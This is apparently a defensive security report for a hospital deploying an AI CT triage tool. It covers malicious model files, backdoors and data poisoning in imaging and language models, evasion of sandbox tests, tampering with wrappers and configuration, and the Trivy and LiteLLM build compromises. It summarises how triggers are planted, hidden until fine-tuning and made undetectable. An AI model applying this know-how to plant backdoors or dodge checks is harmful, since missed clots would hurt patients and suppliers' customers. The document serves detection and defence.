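Malicious code in a pickle doesn't normally pass from a model to its derivatives, because the developer's software writes a new file after retraining. But the code runs on the developer's machine when the original model loads, and can then tamper with anything the developer releases. For the triage tool, the supplier's training computer is therefore at risk before the hospital's server is. Altered weights, however, can survive retraining.

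### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

A scanner inspects a file and warns about suspicious content, while a restricted loader opens the file but blocks any function that isn't on its approved list. PickleBall, a restricted loader built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks the rest.

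The team tested it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Ali and Case later used the same models to test their own tool, ModelShield, which runs a model and monitors what it does to the computer. For a restricted loader, a false alarm means a harmless model failed to load.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | Scanner | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
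| ModelAudit | Scanner | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| ModelShield | Watches the running model | 47 (56%) | 0 |

ModelShield missed 37 models, but 23 of them did nothing harmful when run, and most of those only printed a message. In their 2026 study, Digregorio and colleagues relabelled such models as harmless. Under the new labels, their own tool, which also watches models as they run, caught all the remaining malicious ones with no false alarms. A hospital should still treat the relabelled models as malicious, as the original labels did, because even a harmless message from a stranger shows that someone has tampered with the file.

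The scanners did worse on recent models. Ali and Case used ModelShield to find 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, of which ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison can't be used to rate ModelShield, because the sample includes only models that ModelShield detected. It does show that ModelScan's 89% detection rate on a published collection is a poor guide to how well it detects new attacks.

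A clean result may also mean that the scanner didn't examine the file. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested scanners on 135 groups of related models that the researchers had already labelled as malicious or harmless. ModelScan gave a definite verdict on only 67 groups. All 67 verdicts were correct, so its accuracy would have looked perfect if the other 68 groups were left out. The hospital should ask for the result for each file and count "not supported" as a failed check.

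False alarms matter less to a hospital than to a model hub. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, scanning 105,000 harmless models would produce about 6,300 false alarms. A hospital that checks 20 model files a year would get one or two, or about five at the 25% rate that Qin and colleagues measured for PickleScan on a different set of models. The hospital can investigate each one, so it should choose a scanner that misses few malicious files, even if it raises more false alarms.

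DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, follows a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge what the instructions are for. In the developers' own tests, on a collection they assembled, it detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Nobody has yet shown how it performs against attackers who know how it works.

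### Accepting a model file

Smith and Ingram recommend reputable sources, checksums or signatures, scanning, tests in isolation and enforced safe loading. For the triage tool, this advice becomes six steps, which apply to every model file in an update:

| Step | Who does it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the file from a named source | Supplier | An attacker takes over the publisher's account or uses a nearly identical name |
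| 2. Compare its hash | Supplier for the original, hospital for the delivered file | Someone changed the file before the publisher or supplier computed the hash |
| 3. Scan it | Both | The scanner doesn't support the format or doesn't recognise the attack |
| 4. Convert it to safetensors | Supplier | The conversion runs malicious code or changes the model's results |
| 5. Load it in a sandbox without network access | Both | The malicious code stays inactive during the test |
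| 6. Record the result | Both; the hospital keeps the record | Someone later replaces the file, and the record no longer applies |

The named source should include the publisher, the exact version and the date of download, because a publisher can change a file without changing the model's name. The hash then identifies the exact file. Developers often skip the hash check. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used flagged models, and no pattern included one. The hospital should get the supplier's hash through a separate channel, or use a signed list of hashes.

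The supplier should scan model files with at least two tools that work differently, and the hospital can repeat the scan with one. Scanning takes little time. Even ModelShield, which has to run each model, took a median of 12.3 seconds. The supplier and the hospital should both scan again when the tools get new rules, because one of Hugging Face's scanners could detect the first Keras flaw only after its developers added a rule for it.

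Conversion needs more care because the converter has to open the original file. The supplier should convert the file on a disposable machine with weights-only loading turned on. It should then run the same few hundred scans through the old and new versions and check that the scores agree, apart from tiny rounding differences. The converted file has a new hash, which the supplier sends to the hospital. The supplier also has to delete the pickle from the container, because developers often keep the old file for compatibility and a program could still load it.

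If the supplier delivers a pickle file, the hospital should ask for a converted version rather than convert the file itself, because the supplier won't have tested a file the hospital has altered. If the model has no supplier, the hospital's own team has to do all six steps.

A model can be tested in a sandbox, a separate environment in which a program can do little damage. The sandbox should have no network connection, patient data or real passwords. It needs the same operating system and libraries as the live server, since ModelShield missed five malicious models solely because its test machine lacked certain packages. The tester loads the model and runs it on an artificial scan, because some attacks begin only when the model runs. The tester logs which files the model opens, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts.

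Models normally behave predictably enough for a hospital to check them against a list of permitted actions. In their 2026 study, Digregorio and colleagues covered three frameworks with only 27 kinds of permitted action, and they estimate that an experienced analyst can add another framework in one or two days. The triage model should read its own file and some libraries, and use the graphics card. If it starts a command shell, looks for passwords or tries to reach an outside address, the hospital should reject the update and tell the supplier.

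A sandbox test that shows no malicious behavior is weaker evidence than one that does, because malicious code can wait for a certain date or check whether it is on a real hospital server. The security company JFrog has documented both methods. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model on a public hub that tried to evade this kind of test, but an attacker who targets one supplier has more reason to try. Setting the sandbox's clock forward by a few months and giving it the live server's name would expose the simplest forms of evasion.

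The hospital should record each file's hash and source, the scanners used and their versions, the scan results, the sandbox log and the name of the person who approved the file. If researchers later discover that a model was malicious, the hospital can look up which checks it passed.

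## Testing whether a model has been altered to give wrong answers

A model file can be in a safe format, match the supplier's hash and do nothing suspicious in a sandbox, yet contain a model that someone has deliberately altered to miss clots. Scanners look for executable code, and a model altered in this way contains none. It has the same layers and number of weights as a clean model and differs only in the values of those weights.

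### How a backdoor gets into a model

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's answers come closer to the labels on the training scans. An attacker who can change the training data adds a trigger, such as a faint mark, to some of the scans and relabels them. For the triage tool, these could be scans that show a clot but now carry the label "no clot". The software then minimises a sum:

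total error = error on ordinary scans with their true labels + error on marked scans with the attacker's label

A model can learn to find clots in ordinary scans while also learning to treat a particular mark as strong evidence of "no clot". An accuracy test measures only how well the model reads ordinary scans, so a backdoored model passes it. *DeBackdoor* (2025) explains that someone who controls the training program or the finished weights can produce the same behaviour without changing the training data.

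Checking the training labels catches only the crudest form of data poisoning. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, left every label correct and added a pattern to 20 images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness steps. A model trained on this data gave the attacker's chosen answer for 95.72% of images with the pattern. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that changes labels but not images, and works when as little as 0.1% of the data is altered.

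A backdoor's trigger can look like ordinary data. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* used a pattern of missing measurements in hospital records, where many measurements are normally missing. Poisoning 0.4% of the data gave a 98% success rate against one of the four models tested.

### Backdoors in medical imaging models

In the most detailed recent experiment, reported in *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) attacked four published models for chest X-rays and tissue slides. These models match an image to a text description of each diagnosis. Users often adapt them by training a "prompt", a short set of numbers placed before each description, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers trained the prompt and a nearly invisible noise pattern together, using 32 images per diagnosis and poisoning 5% of them. They also put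 a small patch in the bottom left corner of the triggered images.

They then tried to repair the models by training a new prompt on clean images and pushing it away from the suspect one. These are five of their twelve combinations of model and dataset:

| Model and images | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
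| MedCLIP, MIMIC chest X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% | 54.4% |
| PLIP, colorectal tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy on ordinary images either rose by up to 5.4 percentage points or fell by at most 3. In the other, MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, it fell by 11 points, which would have alerted anyone who knew the expected figure. The figures for clean prompts come from an earlier paper, so the small differences mean little.

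In this attack, the backdoor is in the prompt, which is stored separately from the model in a much smaller file. A hospital that checks only the hash of the main model file would miss it. A prompt and noise pattern made for MedCLIP worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP, though transfer in the other direction was much weaker.

Some imaging models explain their answers by showing which parts of an image led to them, but this is not a reliable safeguard. *Birds look like cars* (2025) reports attacks on such a model for skin lesions and bone X-rays that succeeded about 85% of the time and lowered its accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

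The researchers in these studies did not attack a commercial CT triage product, and they added the triggers to the test images themselves. A real attacker would also have to get the trigger into a patient's scan, or choose a trigger that some scans already contain.

### Poisoned text and clinical language models

A language model that drafts notes or answers clinical questions learns from far more data than an imaging model, much of it from the public web. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues tested how a small amount of false medical text affects such a model. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's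 output rose by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the team's institution, reports that the common open-source benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

Because this attack has no trigger, the model gives more bad answers about vaccines to anyone who asks, and a tester who asks enough questions could find the problem. Alber's team also built a filter that compares the model's output with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. A hospital could run a filter like this on its own server, but it couldn't check a CT score this way because no database lists which scans contain clots.

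Larger training sets don't seem to dilute the effect of poisoned documents on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

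Gibberish output is easy to train into a model and easy to notice. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. The result therefore shows that an attacker needs few documents to plant a simple backdoor, but not that the same attack could make a clinical product give subtly wrong doses.

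### Backdoors that survive further training

A supplier that builds on a public model usually fine-tunes it, meaning that it trains the model further on its own scans. This can erase a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer. It then presents a new attack that fine-tuning switches on.

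The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a public model on data like the victim's and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. Next, the attacker trains the public model to do the victim's task well and to respond to that trigger. Finally, the attacker trains the model to suppress the response, so the released model appears clean. When the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data, the response returns.

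The researchers tested this on microscope slides of lymph nodes. The victim fine-tuned the model on slides from three hospitals and used it on slides from a fourth, and the attacker wanted the model to label tumours as "no tumour". With one common type of model, accuracy at the fourth hospital was 88%, and the trigger changed the answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 72% of the tumour images. A newer type of model reached 99% accuracy, and the trigger changed the answer on 40% of the tumour images. Both attack figures varied between runs by 12 to 14 percentage points either way.

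The effect of hiding the backdoor was clearest on aerial photographs, where the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 0.01% of cases before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. A supplier that tests a public model but not the finished model it builds from it could miss such a backdoor.

The attacker must guess the victim's task and obtain similar data. When the researchers switched from one set of digit images to another that looked different, the share of changed answers fell from 45% to 0.04%. This requirement protects a supplier with an unusual task, but CT triage companies advertise what their products look for.

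### How many test scans it would take

Ordinary test scans work well for detecting a model that has become worse in general. CINA-iPE, the lung clot product from Avicenna.AI, missed 12.2% of clots in its own test. On 100 scans with confirmed clots, a model that performs equally well should miss about 12, and one altered to miss twice as many should miss about 24. The first model would very rarely miss 24 by chance. The example hospital, with four clots a day, can collect these 100 scans in 25 days.

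A backdoor is much harder to find this way. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in 1 of 10,000 scans. The probability that a test of 1,000 scans contains no trigger at all is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90

so nine tests out of ten would miss it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered scan, the hospital needs about 30,000 scans, or 150 days of its normal work.

Even this is optimistic, because a trigger that makes the tool report "no clot" changes nothing on a scan without a clot. If 1 in 50 scans shows a clot, and the trigger is unrelated to clots, only 1 scan in 500,000 has both. This hospital would need about 1.5 million scans, or 20 years' worth, for a 95% chance of seeing one. The error would be one missed clot in a year when the tool misses nearly 180 for ordinary reasons.

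If a backdoor's trigger never occurs naturally, as with a specific noise pattern, testing the model on ordinary scans will not reveal the backdoor, no matter how many are used. The tester has to look for it inside the model or try to find an input that activates it.

### Methods for finding a backdoor

For each possible answer, trigger reconstruction software searches for the smallest change that, applied to almost any image, would make the model give that answer. If one answer needs an unusually small change, that change is probably a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an established tool of this kind, identifies the unusual answer by comparing the answers with one another, which is difficult when a triage model has only two.

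In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020 and held competitions between detectors. They call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, though it takes a lot of computing power. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is faster but works best on small models and when the tester has other models to compare against.

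The programme also found that models often develop triggers without anyone planting them. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this like a planted backdoor. So a reconstructed trigger doesn't prove that anyone attacked the supplier, but the supplier of a clinical product should fix the weakness either way.

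Testers can inspect a model's internal activity, meaning the intermediate values it computes for each training scan. Poisoned scans may produce different values from clean scans that get the same answer, and so form a separate group. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, combined two methods for finding such groups. On a set of very small chest X-rays, poisoning about 47 images produced a 98.9% attack success rate and left accuracy unchanged. The combined detector almost always ranked poisoned images as more suspicious than clean ones, scoring at least 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

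The same detector scored 0.545 on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the images were poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. One likely reason is that the clustering method ignores any group larger than 35% of its category, to avoid false alarms. The attack had added 5,000 poisoned images to a category of 5,000 genuine ones, so they made up half of the category. Attackers can also make detection harder by poisoning less data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes the weaker results of several detectors to attacks that poisoned only as much data as they needed. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, images containing the trigger did not form a single group, so this kind of inspection might miss them.

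A supplier that has a model it knows to be clean can train the suspect model to match it internally. When Jin and colleagues tried this, their attack's success rate fell to 0.3%, but further training on clean data raised it to between 7% and 20%. When they used a partly repaired model instead of a clean one, the rate rose to as much as 47%.

A hospital could instead run another company's tool on the same scans and investigate the disagreements. But if both tools perform like CINA-iPE and make their errors independently, they'll disagree on about 30 of the 200 scans a day, almost always because one has raised a false alarm. The comparison also fails if both companies built their tools from the same backdoored public model.

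These methods perform unevenly, as the table shows. The results for trigger reconstruction and for comparison with a clean model come from tests of the fine-tuning attack, mostly on aerial photographs.

| Method | What the tester needs | A good result | A poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and some images | CLIP-Inspector flagged all 5 altered models of the one type it supports | Neural Cleanse flagged 1 of 10 altered models and suspected the wrong answers |
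| Internal activity | The weights and the full training data | 0.996 or better on small chest X-rays | 0.545 on photographs |
| Comparison with a clean model | The weights and a model known to be clean | Attack success fell to 0.3% | It rose again after further training |

Another tool, DeDe, tries to reject triggered images as they arrive. In the same tests, it rejected 79% to 89% of clean images. On the example server, that would be at least 158 scans a day.

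*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned language models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. All 41 had backdoors that produced a fixed output, which are easier to detect. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen* and found no method that reliably exposes every backdoor. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word pieces to see which one changed the model's behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the true trigger on the list. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but its researchers also knew the triggers in advance.

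A backdoor can be hard to remove even after it has been found. Jin and colleagues deleted the parts of a model that it doesn't use for ordinary images. The attack's success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy, but the attack's success rate rose back to 48%. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. A supplier that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model with one trained from a trusted starting point.

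### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will help, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Testing can miss an alteration when the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. An attacker can alter any model so that it secretly checks each input for a digital signature and gives the attacker's answer when the signature is valid. Finding a single input on which the altered and original models differ would be about as hard as forging a signature, so running more test scans doesn't help, however cleverly the tester chooses them.

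The second result is that, for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even if the tester has the complete network and its training data. The proof doesn't extend to the large networks in CT products, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in the triage tool would be undetectable. It does rule out an efficient test that works on every kind of network, and a supplier that says its scan "guarantees" a clean model is claiming too much.

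### Tampering around an unmodified model

An attacker can also change a model's answers without touching the model. Every model runs inside a wrapper, code that prepares its input and processes its output using settings from a configuration file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the wrapper and the configuration file but left the language and vision-language models unmodified. The wrapper used a secret key, supplied when the program ran, to check whether a hidden marker in its code matched values in the configuration file, and changed the model's output only if they matched. Someone who inspected either file alone would have had little reason for suspicion. They tested the method on fifteen deployments, none of them a clinical product.

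A simpler change could make the triage tool give wrong answers. If the settings file gives a priority flag to any score above 0.5, raising that number to 0.9 makes the tool miss many clots, and the hash of the model file still matches. A small change to how the wrapper resizes each scan or adjusts its brightness can also lower every score.

The hospital should check the hashes of the wrapper, the settings and any prompt files as well as the model. A signature exposes changes made by outsiders, but not those made by a malicious developer at the supplier. Changes to code and settings are easier to review than changes to weights because people can read them. A settings file might have a hundred lines, and the supplier can explain each line that changed.

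### How likely this is in a hospital

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of a planted backdoor in a clinical product. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with eight scenarios that it calls projections, "not documented incidents". In one, someone poisons a medical model before its supplier distributes it. The paper estimates that this would affect 50 to 200 institutions at once and go undetected for more than a year. In another, an insider poisons 250 of a million radiology images. That figure resembles the result for language models, but nobody has tested it on radiology training at this scale.

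The attack seems unlikely, mainly because easier ones exist. A criminal who wants money can encrypt the hospital's files or steal its records without knowing any machine learning. An attacker who wants to harm a particular patient has to get the trigger into that patient's scan, and anyone who can do that can probably edit the scan directly, which would mislead the radiologist too. Real incidents fit this view. Cesarano and Monperrus begin their study of AI supply chains with four, none of which was a planted backdoor: models that ran malicious code when loaded, stolen credentials at LiteLLM, illegal images in a public dataset, and a commercial language model whose accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

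A rare natural trigger would also do little damage at one hospital. If it occurs in 1 of 10,000 scans, the example server would process about seven such scans a year, and about one every seven years would show a clot. An attacker who wanted to hurt more people would need a more common trigger, which is easier to find in testing.

However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because hardly anyone could notice one. A triggered miss looks like an ordinary miss, and hospitals rarely have the training data. The trigger that affects one clot patient in seven years at one hospital would also affect about 29 a year if 200 hospitals of the same size used the software, and no single hospital would see a pattern. A government or an insider might make the effort to affect that many patients.

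A single hospital should spend most of its security budget and attention on defending against attacks that are easier to carry out than backdooring a model. The supplier has more reason to worry about backdoors because one altered model reaches all its customers.

### What the hospital can do and what only the supplier can

The hospital can keep a set of local scans with confirmed answers, including at least 100 clots, that the supplier never sees. Running the model on this set will catch a general loss of accuracy. To look for crude triggers, staff can change details of the clot scans that shouldn't matter, such as the corner markings, the scanner's name in the header or the blank area around the body. If a small change of this kind makes the model miss many clots it had flagged, the supplier has to explain why. The test can't find a trigger that nobody thinks of trying, but it takes only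 a few hours of computing and also exposes shortcuts the model learned by accident.

Keeping radiologists responsible for every scan limits the damage from a backdoor to a delay, provided they don't treat an unflagged scan as a normal one. Monitoring the model's results after installation can reveal broad changes, but probably not a backdoor that is rarely triggered.

Buying a second triage tool only to detect backdoors is hard to justify. Abtahi and colleagues recommend comparing several models, including older versions of the same one, but they say their proposal has not been validated. The hospital would also have to investigate dozens of disagreements between the tools each day.

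Only the supplier can examine the training data, so the hospital should ask who can add scans or change labels, whether the supplier records each change, and whether it has searched the data for unusual groups. The supplier also chooses the public model it builds on, and it should test the finished product for triggers after the last round of training because fine-tuning can activate an inactive backdoor. It can also remove everything outside the patient's body from each scan before the model processes it, which eliminates marks an attacker has placed in the corners but not noise spread across the image.

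A useful test report gives the detection method, how many deliberately backdoored models the supplier tried it on, how many of those it caught, and how many clean models it flagged by mistake. Without those figures, a reader who sees "no backdoor found" can't rule out that the method misses every backdoor.

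## Controlling libraries and the build process

A new version of the triage tool starts as source code on the supplier's computers and reaches the hospital as a sealed container image. In between, a build machine downloads hundreds of packages written by other people. Code in any of these packages can change what the hospital receives or steal data stored on the build machine.

### From source code to container image

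A typical build has six steps:

1. Developers save their code in a repository, often on GitHub, a website that hosts source code.
2. A new change or a timer starts the build machine, which fetches the code and a list of the packages it needs.
3. An installer downloads those packages and their dependencies, mostly from PyPI (the Python Package Index).
4. Other programs test the software and scan it for known flaws.
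5. The machine packs the code, packages and model files onto a base image.
6. It signs the finished image and uploads it to a registry, a server that stores container images.

Each downloaded package or tool can run code on the build machine, usually with access to everything the build itself can reach. Attackers have found several ways in:

| Where | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
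| Packages | Publishes a fake package under an expected name | torchtriton, 2022 |
| Build settings | Hides a command in text that the build machine processes | Ultralytics, 2024 |
| Build tools | Tampers with a scanner that the build runs | Trivy, March 2026 |
| Publishing | Uploads a malicious release with a stolen credential | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
| Release system | Makes the supplier's own system build and sign malicious code | LiteLLM, October 2026 |

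In December 2024, attackers targeted Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software, by submitting code branches with commands in their names to its GitHub repository. Releases that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines followed. LiteLLM told its users that a malicious version of mistralai, a package for using Mistral's language models, appeared in May 2026 in a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages.

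### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source program that scans software for known flaws. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of its automated builds and stole a privileged access token, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. The replacement also took several days, and GitHub's advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) suggests that the attackers may have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

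On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with a ready-made build step that runs Trivy. Users of this step choose a version by its tag, a label that the project can move, and the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code. The altered step ran the malware first and then the genuine scan, so users saw the output they expected.

LiteLLM, the language-model library, scanned its own code with Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's script always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the build steps also shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read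 those credentials.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes from early evidence that the attackers bypassed its build system and uploaded the files directly. This differs from the account by Cesarano and Monperrus, in which the build system signed the attackers' code. LiteLLM's build system did sign attackers' code, but in October.

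The code searched for passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and secrets stored in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it could access Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, it copied all the secrets stored there and tried to install a backdoor on each of those machines. In version 1.82.7 the code ran when a program loaded one LiteLLM module, but in 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

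FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how malware in LiteLLM reached an engineer at the AI research company. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM; a plugin in a code editor had brought it in. A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware, because each copy started Python again, which started another copy, until the machine crashed.

### How long the packages were available

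Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM package was available on PyPI. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours, and the times in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) imply about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

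PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. By its timeline, the first report of malware arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the quarantine can't have happened 40 minutes after the upload. Aqua's report doesn't affect this because its exposure times are for Trivy, five days earlier. A supplier searching its build logs should still use the longer period LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

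The estimates of reach differ for the same reason. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads during the attack, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 in PyPI's download data over only 46 minutes, as Willison (2026) notes. Neither figure is the number of victims, because one build machine can download the same package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations simply took the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version rules that allowed the malicious releases.

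### What it would have done to the triage tool

A CT triage tool has little reason to contain LiteLLM. If version 1.82.8 had reached the isolated server anyway, it would have collected the PACS password and any keys stored there. The firewall would have stopped it from sending them out, unless the server could reach the internet through the supplier's tunnel. It could have crashed the server even without a connection, so the hospital might still have lost its triage flags.

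The supplier's build machine is a much better target because it normally has internet access. The Trivy malware searched for passwords, VPN settings and private encryption keys. An attacker with the supplier's VPN keys could pose as its service engineer and might reach the triage server if the tunnel is always open. Stealing the supplier's signing key would let an attacker produce a false update that passes the hospital's signature check.

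The quarterly release is only a small part of this risk. Suppose a build machine always installs the newest LiteLLM and starts builds at random times. The malicious versions were available for 152 minutes, so a single build that quarter would have had about a 1 in 850 chance of starting during that time. A machine that builds once a day would have had an 11% chance on 24 March, and a machine that builds ten times a day would have had a 67% chance of at least one build starting in that period. Suppliers often build many times a day to test their code, and developers' laptops install packages too. The supplier has to protect all these machines, even though the hospital receives only one build a quarter.

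### Exact versions with hashes

A supplier can use a lock file to fix the exact version of each package and record the hash of every package archive. The installer then rejects anything that doesn't match. This would have kept the malicious LiteLLM versions out of any build whose lock file predated them. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected in March because its build used fixed versions. Checking a hash would also have stopped LiteLLM's script from installing the tampered copy of Trivy.

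A list of package versions, such as the one the common command "pip freeze" produces, is weaker than a list that includes hashes. GitHub tags are weaker still because they can be moved to different code, as the attackers did with old Trivy tags. Users could have avoided this by specifying the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code.

Pinning the Trivy build step to a commit didn't protect everyone. Some users had pinned it to a commit from before 9 April 2025, which called a second component by its tag, so they received a safe first component and a malicious second one. The supplier therefore has to pin indirect dependencies and build tools as well as the packages it chose itself. Pinning doesn't help if someone adds a malicious version to the lock file during a routine upgrade.

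### An internal package mirror

A supplier can make its build machines install packages only from an internal mirror. If the mirror holds only approved packages, a new malicious release can't reach the build until somebody approves it. This would also have blocked the fake torchtriton package.

A mirror that fetches packages on demand would have passed on the malicious LiteLLM versions, and could have kept serving its stored copies after PyPI removed the originals. Filters can help. Sonatype reports that its filter blocked both versions within seconds of publication, but the company has a commercial interest in that claim, and one success doesn't establish how often the filter misses malicious packages.

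### Publishing credentials and separate build environments

The attackers were able to use LiteLLM's publishing credential days after the tampered Trivy appeared because the credential was permanent. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishing, in which the build platform proves its identity for each release and receives a credential that soon expires, so a thief has to use it almost at once. Running Trivy in an environment without publishing credentials would also have protected LiteLLM.

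LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March with both of these measures. It also moved releases to a separate repository and began signing its container images, as Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Attackers still got past these protections seven months later.

The second attack began with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published on 27 May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing it, but nobody revoked the key. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on 10 October the attacker used the key to obtain a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The token gave control of every repository and counted as having already passed two-factor authentication. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

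The release repository required approval for changes, which the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch the requirement off and then pointed the release system at a malicious repository. Normally, an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office also had to approve each release, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

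Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious release. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. This time the release also went to LiteLLM's container registries, so users of the container were no longer safe by default.

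Short-lived credentials protect against theft from a build machine, but not against someone who controls the whole release process. A supplier should therefore ensure that no single account can both remove an approval rule and publish. Revoking old keys matters at least as much. Aqua's incomplete replacement of its keys allowed the March attacks, and a key LiteLLM had forgotten allowed the October attack. After a break-in, a supplier should test that each old key no longer works.

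### Rebuilding the software and recording the build

A reproducible build produces an identical file every time from the same source code, tools and packages. Two separate machines can each build the product and compare hashes, and a difference shows that something other than the agreed source went into one of the builds. This comparison would probably have exposed both LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious code was not in the official source. It wouldn't expose malicious code in the source itself or in a package that both machines install.

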